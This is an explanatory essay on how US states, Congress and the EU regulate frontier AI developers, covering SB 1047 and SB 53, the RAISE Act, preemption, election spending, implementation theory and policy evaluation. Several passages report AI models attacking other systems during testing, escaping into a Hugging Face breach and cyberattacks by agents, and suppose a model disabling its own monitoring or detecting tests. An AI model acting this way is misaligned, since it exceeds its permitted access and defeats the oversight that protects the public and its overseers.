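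Opposing coalitions can still reach agreements. A crisis can change the balance of power between them, and a long stalemate can make both sides willing to bargain. Coalitions can also learn from each other, mostly about secondary matters, and most easily when a respected expert group gives them a shared set of facts. Sabatier recommended watching a dispute for ten years or more, and the American coalitions on advanced AI have existed in roughly their present form for about three years. People may still be moving between them more freely than the framework predicts.

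### How often lobbying works

In *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Frank Baumgartner and four co-authors followed 98 policy issues in Washington. They found the issues by asking lobbyists what they had been working on recently, so the sample wasn't limited to well-known disputes. About four years later, policy hadn't changed at all on roughly 60% of the issues, but most of the changes that did happen were large.

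In the study, money was only weakly related to who won. One reason is that there are often rich groups on both sides of an issue, as there are now with Anthropic and OpenAI's investors. Another is that existing policy already reflects powerful groups' earlier victories, so they often need only to defend it. This doesn't show that money is useless, because the study covered only issues that lobbyists had already taken up and left out any that nobody could afford to raise.

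The success rate for state AI bills looks lower. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) cites CCIA's count of 1,134 bills introduced in 2025, of which states enacted 131, or about 12%. CCIA is a trade group that complains about a patchwork of state laws, so it has a reason to count broadly, and some of the bills it counts may have nothing to do with catastrophic risk. The rate for bills on frontier developers could be quite different. Still, an advocate can't conclude much from losing one bill, because most bills fail.

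Access to officials is another possible measure of influence. In 2023, 87% of senior European Commission officials' meetings on AI were with industry. Those meetings probably affected details that outsiders never saw, but the EU still adopted its AI Act the next year.

### How California got from SB 1047 to SB 53

Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It would have made developers of the most expensive models take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors every year. The attorney general could have sued them. The Center for AI Safety's advocacy arm co-sponsored the bill, and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton supported it, as did Elon Musk. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it, and OpenAI argued that the federal government should deal with such risks. Several Democrats in Congress, including Nancy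 Pelosi, also opposed the bill. The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li opposed it too because she worried about its effects on open models and academic research.

That August, Wiener tried to win over the doubters by dropping a proposed state agency for frontier models and the threat of perjury charges for false statements, and by limiting the attorney general's power to sue before harm occurred. Anthropic, which had asked for some of these changes, then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Both houses passed the bill by large margins.

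Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that the bill selected models by their size and cost, so it could miss small but dangerous ones and give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that it ignored whether people were using a model in a risky setting. Lobbying may also have mattered, but his stated reasons left him room to sign a different bill.

He also asked a group of experts, led by Li and two colleagues, to advise the state. This was a clever choice for legitimation, because one of the best-known opponents of SB 1047 was now helping to define a good law. The group's final report in June 2025 favoured transparency, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and independent assessment. SB 53 had started the year as a smaller bill on whistleblowers and public computing, and Wiener then expanded it to follow much of that advice. Newsom signed it on 29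 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

| | SB 1047, as passed in 2024 | SB 53, as signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Shutdown | Keep the ability to shut the model down | No duty |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | No duty to hire an auditor |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
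| Whistleblowers | Protected | Protected |
| Largest penalties | Tied to the cost of the computing used in training | Up to $1 million per violation |

Three important actors became more supportive between SB 1047 and SB 53. For Newsom, the new bill built on work by his own experts. Anthropic went from lukewarm approval to an endorsement, which was easy because it already published a safety framework and would benefit if its rivals had to do the same. Dean Ball opposed SB 1047 but supported SB 53.

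Most of this movement was on secondary beliefs, as Sabatier would expect. Ball had also changed his mind about how soon the danger might arrive, which is closer to the policy core. Other opponents hardly changed their positions. OpenAI didn't endorse SB 53 and urged California to accept compliance with federal or European arrangements instead. Technology trade groups still objected to separate state rules.

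Wiener gave up the duty most likely to make a developer change a dangerous model. In return, he got a law that makes developers describe their precautions. Whether that was a good compromise depends on what SB 1047's supporters could otherwise have had, and after the veto they had no law.

### New York and the states that followed

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, written by Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, in June 2025. The bill was stricter than SB 53 and would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Fines could have reached $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

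Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, but only after the sponsors agreed to amendments that brought it much closer to California's law. They dropped the ban on releasing risky models and cut the maximum fines to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The sponsors kept a 72-hour deadline for incident reports and got a new state office to oversee developers. A governor can often get changes to a bill without vetoing it, so this veto point is easy to miss in a list of laws that passed.

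Legislators elsewhere also took up bills, including SB 315 in Illinois. Under California's SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, private bodies approved by the state would certify developers, and certified developers would get a defence against some lawsuits. Unlike SB 1047, this gives companies a reason to support oversight. But if several certifiers compete for customers, a developer can look for the most lenient one, and people harmed by its model could then find it harder to win in court.

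A state bill can also fail because of opposition from Washington, even though the federal government has no vote in the state legislature. In Utah, the Republican Doug Fiefia proposed an AI bill covering safety plans, incident reports and whistleblower protection, and a House committee approved it without dissent. In February 2026, the White House wrote to the state Senate's leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill then died. Fiefia has since unseated a state senator and plans to bring the proposal back.

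### Election money and the new Congress

Bores ran for Congress in 2026, and his Manhattan primary became a test of whether the industry could punish the author of an AI law. Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political fund that can raise and spend unlimited sums) backed by Brockman and Andreessen, spent $8 million against him. Public First, a rival network whose donors include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, spent $15 million to support him, but he lost.

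His supporters had spent almost twice as much as Leading the Future, so money alone doesn't explain the result. But a state legislator thinking of sponsoring a similar law now knows that opponents might spend $8 million against them. The victory also cost the winners future donations. After protests from OpenAI's employees, Brockman withdrew a planned $25 million donation, and the venture capitalist Ron Conway said he wouldn't give again.

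Both networks then became more cautious. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found from federal records that they had spent $50.7 million on the primaries, but by late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Public First's own figures put its total for the midterms at more than $63 million, compared with at least $54 million for Leading the Future.

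Leading the Future saw 41 of its 48 candidates elected, compared with 10 of 17 for Public First, but many of its candidates ran in safe seats and would have won anyway. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that most Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost, which is hard to reconcile with 41 wins in 48 unless Stan counted only the later, riskier races. In South Carolina, Leading the Future spent more than $4.1 million on the Republican Senate candidate Darline Graham, who lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points.

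Winning candidates don't always do what their supporters hoped, either. In Florida, Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who became governor-elect and came out in favour of state AI rules that its funders opposed. Wiener and Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's 2024 law, both won House seats with help from Public First, and they at least have records that their supporters could check.

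Democrats won both chambers in November, many of them after campaigning against technology companies. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) describes the result as a warning to politicians who side with the AI industry. AI's effect on the vote is harder to estimate. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice, but the question itself prompted them to think about AI, and a voter angry about a data centre's electricity use may have no opinion on loss of control.

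The veto points remain despite the new Democratic majorities of at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Even if every Democrat supports a bill, it needs up to four Republican senators to end debate. If Trump vetoes it and every member votes, an override takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so up to 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators would have to vote against their own president.

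Democrats can also block each other. Hakeem Jeffries, who is likely to become House speaker, declined in October to rule out a special committee on AI. Some incoming committee leaders have since lobbied against one because they would lose some of their jurisdiction. More than two dozen members of both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which can help write bills but can't schedule a vote on them.

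### The fight over state laws

The biggest federal dispute about AI law so far has been over preemption, the power of federal law to override state law. Companies want it because one national rule is cheaper to follow than fifty. Many supporters of regulation fear that Congress would cancel the state laws and put little in their place.

In 2025, Republicans tried to put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a budget bill, which can pass the Senate without 60 votes. On 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Senators were less united than that margin suggests, since some wanted a shorter or different freeze, and members often join the winning side once the result is clear. By November, Republicans were circulating new language, according to Quinlan's *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (2025).

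Trump then acted without Congress. In December 2025, Executive Order 14365 told the attorney general to create a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. The order also cut off some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws. EPIC's president, Alan Butler, replied that the president has no authority to eliminate state laws. He is probably right, since only a statute or the Constitution can override them, but a lawsuit or a threat to funding can still change what a state does, and Colorado rewrote its law before a judge had ruled on it.

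The administration tried other routes in 2026. In March, it asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July, the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override a law like Colorado's wherever the two conflict. ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse* reports that by October the attorney general had merged the Justice Department's task force into a larger one, which mainly coordinates cases against criminals and foreign states that misuse AI.

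In Congress, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan proposed a compromise draft that combined federal duties for developers with a three-year override of state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a safety group that thought the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI". That June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against a three-year freeze. Fiefia, one of the signers, later said that "three years is a lifetime in AI".

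Obernolte and Trahan introduced the Frontier Act in July. It would have stopped states from adding requirements for AI developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, the main subjects of SB 53 and RAISE. After the election, Trahan began to rewrite it. On 19 November, her office described a "floor", which would let stricter state laws survive.

If the federal law gave developers ten days to report an incident, a floor would replace California's 15-day deadline but leave New York's 72-hour deadline in force. Under a ceiling, companies would have ten days everywhere. A floor is harder to apply when a state law is stricter in one way and weaker in another, for example if it requires faster reports but covers fewer kinds of incident. A court or an agency would then have to decide whether the state law is more protective overall.

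The rewrite would also require disclosures and audits for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors. In September, none of the main proposals specifically covered this. But the floor removes most of what industry wanted from the bill, and Obernolte hasn't agreed to the changes. Trahan may go ahead without him. She could probably still pass the bill in the House, where Democrats will have the votes, but in the Senate she will need Republicans like him.

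## Implementing the policy

If Trahan's rewritten bill becomes law, a federal agency will have to hire people, write guidance, set up a way to receive reports and decide what to do about a company that sends a bad one. Governments often don't finish such work. Gaikwad and colleagues cite researchers who searched public records and could verify implementation of fewer than 40% of 45 federal AI requirements. Some agencies may have complied without publishing the evidence, so the real figure could be higher.

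### Seventy agreements in Oakland

In the late 1960s, the US Economic Development Administration set out to reduce unemployment among minority residents of Oakland, California. It planned to spend about $23 million, mostly on public works such as an aircraft hangar and a marine terminal, and the employers who benefited were supposed to hire unemployed residents. Officials hoped for about 3,000 jobs. Three years later, they had spent about $3 million and created very few.

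The programme had money and hardly any declared opponents. In *Implementation*, first published in 1973, Pressman and Wildavsky (1984) blamed its failure mainly on the number of people who had to cooperate. The federal agency, the city, the port and private employers had different priorities and deadlines, and a delay by one could hold up the rest. *The EDA in Oakland*, a later essay on the book, quotes their name for this difficulty, "the complexity of joint action".

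Pressman and Wildavsky counted 70 separate agreements that the programme needed. Suppose each has the same chance *p* of success, and the chances are independent:

chance that all 70 succeed = p^70

If *p* is 99%, the result is about 0.49. At 95% it falls to 0.03, and at 80% it is less than one in a million. The same calculation applies to the eight hurdles for a bill in Congress, but a programme can face many more after the bill passes.

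In 1982, the political scientist Elinor Bowen replied that people don't usually give up after one refusal. If they can make *n* attempts at each agreement, with the same chance every time, the formula becomes:

chance that all 70 succeed = (1 − (1 − p)^n)^70

| Chance per attempt | One attempt | Two attempts | Three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 49% | 99% | Over 99.9% |
| 95% | 3% | 84% | 99% |
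| 80% | 0.00002% | 6% | 57% |

Bowen also suggested that officials bundle agreements. If they combine the 70 into ten packages and each package has an 80% chance of success, the chance of getting all ten is 11%, or 66% with two attempts at each. The 80% is optimistic, since a package contains more to object to than a single agreement.

Agreements can also build momentum, because people are more willing to join something that others have already joined. Suppose the first agreement has an 80% chance and each success cuts the risk of failure at the next one by a tenth. The chance of getting all 70 is about 12%, even with a single attempt at each.

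Nobody measured any of these probabilities. *Improbable Implementation* (Alexander, 1989) found no empirical basis for the original estimates and concluded that the apparent proof depends on its assumptions. The same objection applies to Bowen's more optimistic estimates. The arithmetic is still useful for comparing tactics, since it shows how much a second attempt can raise the chance of success.

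Trying again only helps if the first refusal was partly bad luck. An agency that can't hire engineers because its salaries are too low will have the same problem next month. Retries also take time. If each attempt has an 80% chance of success, getting 70 agreements takes about 88 attempts on average. If the attempts happen one after another and each takes a month, the 18 or so refusals add about a year and a half. METR's time horizon would double four times during that delay if the usual estimate of a four-month doubling time holds.

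### Starting from the law or from the people who carry it out

Around 1980, Paul Sabatier, who later developed the advocacy coalition framework, and Daniel Mazmanian listed six conditions under which a law is likely to achieve its aims:

1. Its objectives are clear and consistent.
2. It rests on a sound theory of what causes the problem, and gives officials power over enough of those causes.
3. It assigns the work to a sympathetic agency with enough money and authority, and leaves few veto points.
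4. The officials in charge are committed and skilled.
5. Interest groups, legislators and the executive continue to support it.
6. Conflicting policies or changes in society don't undermine it.

This is a top-down account, because it starts from the law and judges implementation by how closely everyone else follows it. *The Policy Implementation Process* (1975) starts at a similar point, after a government has passed legislation and committed funds. One democratic argument for this approach is that elected legislators chose the objectives, so officials shouldn't be free to replace them with their own.

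Bottom-up researchers start with the people who deal with the problem every day. In 1980, Michael Lipsky argued that teachers, police officers and welfare workers have more cases than they can handle properly, so they develop habits for coping. Those habits become the policy that the public actually experiences. *Democratic Policy Implementation in an Ambiguous World* (2023) similarly argues that problems get solved only when people behave differently.

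When governments regulate frontier developers, many of the people in the position Lipsky describes work for the companies. For example, an engineer who finds something odd in a model's logs has to decide whether to tell the compliance team. If the state receives no reports, a top-down analyst will check whether the law defines incidents too narrowly or sets fines too low, while a bottom-up analyst will ask what happened to the last engineer who spoke up. Both should investigate, since a better definition won't help if engineers are afraid to report what they find.

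### What the EU's AI Office has done

Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission's AI Office oversees the companies that provide general-purpose AI models, while national authorities enforce the rules for most other AI systems. In 2025, the Commission said the office had more than 125 staff, but that included lawyers, economists and administrators, and much of the office's work had nothing to do with dangerous models.

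Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) sets out the duties. Every provider must prepare technical documentation, tell companies that build on its model what the model can and can't do, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of models with systemic risk must also test them for weaknesses, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from cyberattacks. These duties began on 2 August 2025, though providers have longer to comply for models that were already on the market before that date. The Commission couldn't enforce the duties until a year after they began.

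A duty to "reduce systemic risks" doesn't specify which tests an engineer should run or when to stop. In other industries, European technical standards usually supply such details, and a company that follows them is presumed to comply with the law. Standards for advanced AI are still incomplete, as *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) notes, drawing on Bengio's report. Missing standards are also one reason the EU postponed its separate rules for high-risk AI systems.

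The Code of Practice fills some of this gap for general-purpose models. Independent experts wrote it in consultation with companies and other groups, and the EU published it on 10 July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter is for providers of the most advanced models. A company that signs the code still has to obey the law, but can use the code to show that it does.

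OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have signed the code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign, complaining that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. Meta's complaint is a problem for a voluntary code, because companies may in practice treat anything in it as a legal requirement. The code is still a good example of Bowen's bundling, because the AI Office doesn't have to negotiate every test with every developer if most of them accept one document.

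The AI Office's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers. The maximum fine for failures such as inadequate safeguards is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million.

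The office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as 29 August. Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One went to some of the most advanced developers and covered safety, security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published detailed summaries of their training data or taken part in informal talks with the office. Arab48 links the figure of 30 to safety measures, but Mondaq's more detailed account suggests that most of those companies received questions about copyright.

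It is less clear how much force these requests had. Mondaq calls requests for information legally binding, but the August ones were titled "Simple request for information". When the AI Office sends a simple request about an AI system, the company may decline to reply but can be fined for a misleading answer. For general-purpose models, the Commission must warn providers that incomplete answers can also lead to fines. If the answers aren't good enough, the office can do its own evaluation of the model.

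The Commission became more outspoken after people learned of the attacks by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, quotes the spokesman Thomas Regnier as saying in September that the AI Act was "not just a set of rules on paper anymore", and that the Commission could recall a model in extreme cases. In October, Commissioner Henna Virkkunen met the scientific panel, 60 experts who advise the AI Office, and later confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients of its requests.

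Some lawyers doubt that the AI Act covers the attacks, because they happened during testing and the Act applies to models on the market. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official who said the Commission won't apply the rules while a model stays inside a test, but will if the model gets out and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

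That is a sensible reading of the Act's purpose, but a court might not accept it. That reading also allows the AI Office to act only after a test has gone wrong. The rules on systemic risk would be much more useful against loss of control if they clearly required a secure test beforehand.

By early December, the Commission had apparently fined nobody and recalled no models under these rules. Four months is too short to call that a failure, since an investigation that ends in a large fine has to survive a legal challenge. But the AI Office's workload is growing. On 2 December, a ban on AI systems that create non-consensual sexual images took effect, and The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that the office will share enforcement of the ban with national authorities. The office has already set up a complaints tool.

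### California's first year under SB 53

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, three months after Newsom signed it, while the EU took two years to get from adopting the AI Act to enforcing its rules on general-purpose models. SB 53 is easier to implement because it mostly requires companies to publish and report information. The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* praises this approach for leaving developers free to experiment and basing rules on demonstrated risks.

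The publishing duties caused the least trouble, since several of the largest developers already had safety frameworks. They must now also review these frameworks every year and publish a transparency report before releasing a new or substantially changed model. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) lists another duty that could turn out to be more valuable. Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The Hugging Face breach began with this kind of internal use.

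The number of incidents that developers reported in 2026 isn't public. DWT's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains that the reports are exempt from the state's public records law. The exemption protects trade secrets and details that hackers could use, but it also means outsiders can't check whether companies are reporting anything. According to the law firm ZwillGen, the Office of Emergency Services must publish annual, anonymised summaries from 1 January 2027. The attorney general must do the same for whistleblower reports.

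The Hugging Face breach, the best-known incident of the year, may not appear in the summary because the state said it fell below SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI could therefore have complied fully with the law without telling the state about the breach. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that in August OpenAI itself called for an amendment to have developers monitor models during training and testing for attempts to get past other companies' security.

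No penalty under SB 53 has become public either. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation had predicted that enforcement would be difficult. Its *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that the state has no systematic way to check whether companies follow their frameworks, so it has to rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Whistleblowers are probably the most important of these, because much of the evidence is inside the companies. Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025) found that late amendments had narrowed the group of people the law protects.

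In November, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over cyberattacks by its agents. It isn't clear that the suit relies on SB 53, so it may be little evidence of whether that law can be enforced.

Newsom had already ordered a review in September, asking state agencies how to bring loss-of-control incidents within the reporting duty and how to get outsiders to verify companies' frameworks, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The answers came out on 18 November in Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). They included a 48-hour deadline for incident reports and protection for whistleblowers who are contractors or former employees, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. These remain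 recommendations, and most would need new legislation.

Even without new legislation, officials have a lot to decide. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) lists questions such as which companies the law covers, how detailed a framework has to be and how to sort incident reports by urgency. Sorting reports is harder than it sounds. Suppose the office receives 300 reports of minor faults and one from a developer whose model briefly disabled its own monitoring. Someone has to recognise that the developer's report matters most, although nobody was hurt, and know which other companies to warn.

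### New York prepares to join in

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The new oversight office is part of the state's Department of Financial Services, which has long experience of supervising companies but much less of advanced AI. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus among state laws around publishing and implementing safety frameworks, so developers can probably reuse much of what they wrote for California. The larger change for them is having 72 hours to investigate an incident instead of California's 15 days, which requires a procedure that works over a weekend.

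New York would benefit from a full account of California's first year, but California doesn't have to publish incident summaries until the day the RAISE Act takes effect. SB 53 allows officials to share individual reports with the federal government and "appropriate" state agencies, but it isn't clear that these include a regulator in another state. New York's officials may therefore have to design their reporting form without knowing which questions produced useful answers in California. An informal call between the two offices could still help, even if nobody discusses a particular company.

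### Why regulators depend on the companies

Every regulator of frontier developers needs people who understand the models, but there are few of them, and they change jobs often. *Trust but Verify* was written by members of this small group. One of them, Michael Chen, now works at the California Office of Emergency Services, and another is at Anthropic. Dean Ball, who advised them, has joined OpenAI. An agency can gain a great deal from one such person, then lose it when a company makes a better offer. Xavier recommends that public institutions monitor AI capabilities themselves, which would require them to keep technical staff permanently.

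A skilled official also needs access to the model. The AI Office can evaluate a model when a company's documents don't settle a question, but SB 53 gives California no comparable power. Outside auditors could do the work for the state, but they often depend on the developer's goodwill. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies so that they get more work, according to CalMatters. Newsom's experts therefore suggested that the state consider assigning auditors to companies. Auditors might then be tougher, but the state would have to know enough to choose good ones.

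Without access, officials have to rely on what companies tell them. This is a reasonable starting point because the companies know their models best, which is why Bommasani and colleagues recommended "trust but verify". So far, California has trusted companies much more than it has verified their claims. Even a company's warnings are hard to interpret. cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* reports that Virkkunen thought claims about AI wiping out humanity might be partly marketing. Whether or not she is right, an official who suspects this needs evidence from outside the company.

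Vague duties make all of this worse. The California Assembly committee's analysis of SB 53 noted that the bill set no particular standards for companies' disclosures. This lets companies adopt better methods as they appear, but because the law holds them to their own frameworks, it also gives them a reason to write vague ones. Suppose one developer promises to have an outside laboratory test every model for hacking ability before release, while another promises "appropriate" testing. If both skip the outside test, only the first has clearly broken its promise.

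The bottleneck varies by jurisdiction. California would probably gain more from a broader definition of an incident than from ten extra engineers, because engineers can't analyse incidents that aren't reported. The AI Office already has stronger powers, so it is more likely to need people who can read a 200-page answer and notice which test is missing.

### What safety researchers do at this stage

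Safety researchers already do a lot of this work. Yoshua Bengio chaired the group that drafted the technical safety measures in the EU's Code of Practice, and Marta Ziosi was a vice-chair of the group on risk assessment. Bengio now sits on the scientific panel that advises the AI Office. Some researchers, like Chen in California, have joined the agencies that carry out the rules.

Others work as outside evaluators at organisations such as METR. California is setting up a register and standards for AI auditors, which should create more of these jobs. A researcher who joins an agency has less freedom to publish than one at a university, but can ask developers questions they are legally required to answer.

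Relying on so few people is risky. If the same researchers write a code, advise the regulator that uses it and later take jobs at the companies it covers, they may all overlook the same problem, or hesitate to criticise a future employer. Rules on conflicts of interest can reduce this risk, but very strict ones would exclude many of the people who know enough to help.

Much of the remaining work is writing technical standards, which is slow and brings little recognition. Someone has to decide how long a test for autonomous hacking should run, how to isolate the computers it uses, and what a developer should do if the model appears to detect that it is being tested. Most agency lawyers can't answer these questions, and the company engineers who often know the answers work for employers that would benefit from an easy test.

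## Evaluating the policy

Once a law on frontier developers has been in force for a year or two, people will ask whether it works, and they may mean any of four things. The examples here use a law that requires developers to report serious incidents.

| Question | What would answer it |
|---|---|
| Did companies follow the rule? | A comparison of the incidents that happened with those that developers reported |
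| Did the policy produce its outputs? | The reports on file and the warnings that the agency passed on |
| Did outcomes change? | The number of incidents and the harm they did, before and after the law |
| Did the policy cause the change? | An estimate of what would have happened without the law |

A good result on one evaluation question can hide a bad result on another. Under California's SB 53, for example, a developer could report everything the law requires and still leave out a breach like the one at Hugging Face. Incidents could also become rarer because developers found a better training method, rather than because of the law.

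Causation is easiest to judge for outputs. Several of the largest developers published safety frameworks before SB 53 required them, so the law deserves little credit for the first versions of those documents. It deserves more credit for the summaries of risk from internal use, which developers previously had no duty to send to California. There is much less evidence about the law's effect on outcomes, especially the disasters that people in AI safety worry about most.

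### What years without a disaster can show

Suppose there is a 1% chance of an AI disaster each year, and a new law either cuts this to 0.5% or does nothing. An evaluator starts out thinking the two equally likely. If *n* years then pass without a disaster, the odds that the law worked are:

odds = (0.995 ÷ 0.99)^n

| Years without a disaster | Chance of this if the law did nothing | Chance of this if the law halved the risk | Evaluator's confidence that the law worked |
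|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.4% | 95.1% | 51.3% |
| 50 | 60.5% | 77.8% | 56.3% |
| 100 | 36.6% | 60.6% | 62.3% |

So a decade without a disaster should hardly change her mind. She would need about 580 years without one to become 95% confident that the law had halved the risk. A disaster in the first year would be stronger evidence than a century without one, but it would only lower her confidence from 50% to 33%.

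The calculation is also too generous, because it assumes the underlying risk stays the same. If more capable models double the risk while the law halves it, disasters will be as likely as before, and the law will look useless.

Evaluators often account for changing conditions by comparing places that have a policy with places that don't. That works badly for frontier AI laws because only a few companies are at the frontier, and they sell much the same models everywhere. If OpenAI changes its testing to satisfy California, the models it sells in Texas will probably go through the new tests too. Smaller developers that the law doesn't cover aren't a fair comparison either, since their models lack the capabilities that led California to regulate the larger developers.

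### New York City's law on hiring algorithms

Local Law 144 shows how much can go wrong even when the harm is common. The New York City law applies to employers that use certain automated tools to screen job applicants. Since July 2023, these employers have had to have an independent auditor test the tools for race and sex bias every year, publish a summary of the audit, and tell applicants about the tool. The law doesn't address catastrophic risk, but several groups have evaluated it in detail.

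The main number in each audit is the impact ratio. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's impact ratio is 40% divided by 50%, or 0.8. US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but Local Law 144 doesn't require any particular result.

In autumn 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched for the documents as a job applicant might, spending up to half an hour on each employer. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that the students checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants.

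The study found no report for about 95% of the employers, but it can't show that they broke the law. An employer largely decides for itself whether a tool influences its decisions enough to fall under the law. A missing report could therefore mean that the employer has no such tool, thinks its tool is exempt, put the report somewhere obscure, or is breaking the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". When they contacted the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law didn't apply to them.

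The reports that employers published looked reassuring, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. But in interviews for a companion study, auditors said many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that line. Some had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't publish it. Withholding an audit can make sense for an employer, because the city's fines come to at most $547,500 a year for one continuing violation, while a published report of bias could help applicants win a much more expensive lawsuit.

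For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024. In this larger collection, 53% had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. Each audit contains many ratios, and a single low one is enough to put it in that 53%, so the result contradicts the earlier study less than it seems to.

The bigger problem was missing data. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. Suppose that in the example above, another 50 applicants hadn't given their sex. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them all, the women's selection rate would be 40 out of 150, and their impact ratio would fall to 0.53. If it advanced them all, the ratio would be 1.2. Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the real audits and found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8 in the worst case. The worst case is unlikely,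 and under a milder assumption the figure was 28%. Some audits hardly measured the tool, including one that used applicant scores from a random number generator.

So the law produced outputs, but nobody can say whether it reduced discrimination. It may also have had an unintended effect. According to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024), some employers avoided the tools even though the city wasn't enforcing the law. Avoiding them helps applicants only if human recruiters are less biased than the software, and no law requires employers to publish audits of their recruiters.

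In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the New York City department that enforces Local Law 144. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's hotline, and 75% of their calls about hiring tools never reached the department. The department had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, but when the Comptroller's staff checked the same companies, they found at least 17 possible violations.

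Even the Comptroller's count is a poor measure of overall compliance. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the 32 companies came from lists of employers that had published audits. An employer that used a biased tool and published nothing wouldn't have been on the lists.

### Scoring companies on their promises

Researchers have had to evaluate frontier developers mostly from the outside. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 companies on the eight commitments the White House obtained from AI companies in 2023. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI had the highest, 83.3%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could use to run a copy. The average there was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

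These scores depend on what companies had made public, so a company that scored zero may have excellent security that it doesn't discuss. The problem is similar to that of the missing audit reports in New York, although here everyone at least knows which companies made the promise. The paper recommends that companies disclose how they meet their commitments in a way that others can verify. A company has good reason not to publish a plan of its defences, but it could let an outside specialist inspect them and publish the conclusion.

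Companies tend to promise things they already do, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that the commitments had changed anything. An evaluator would also need to know what each company was doing before it signed.

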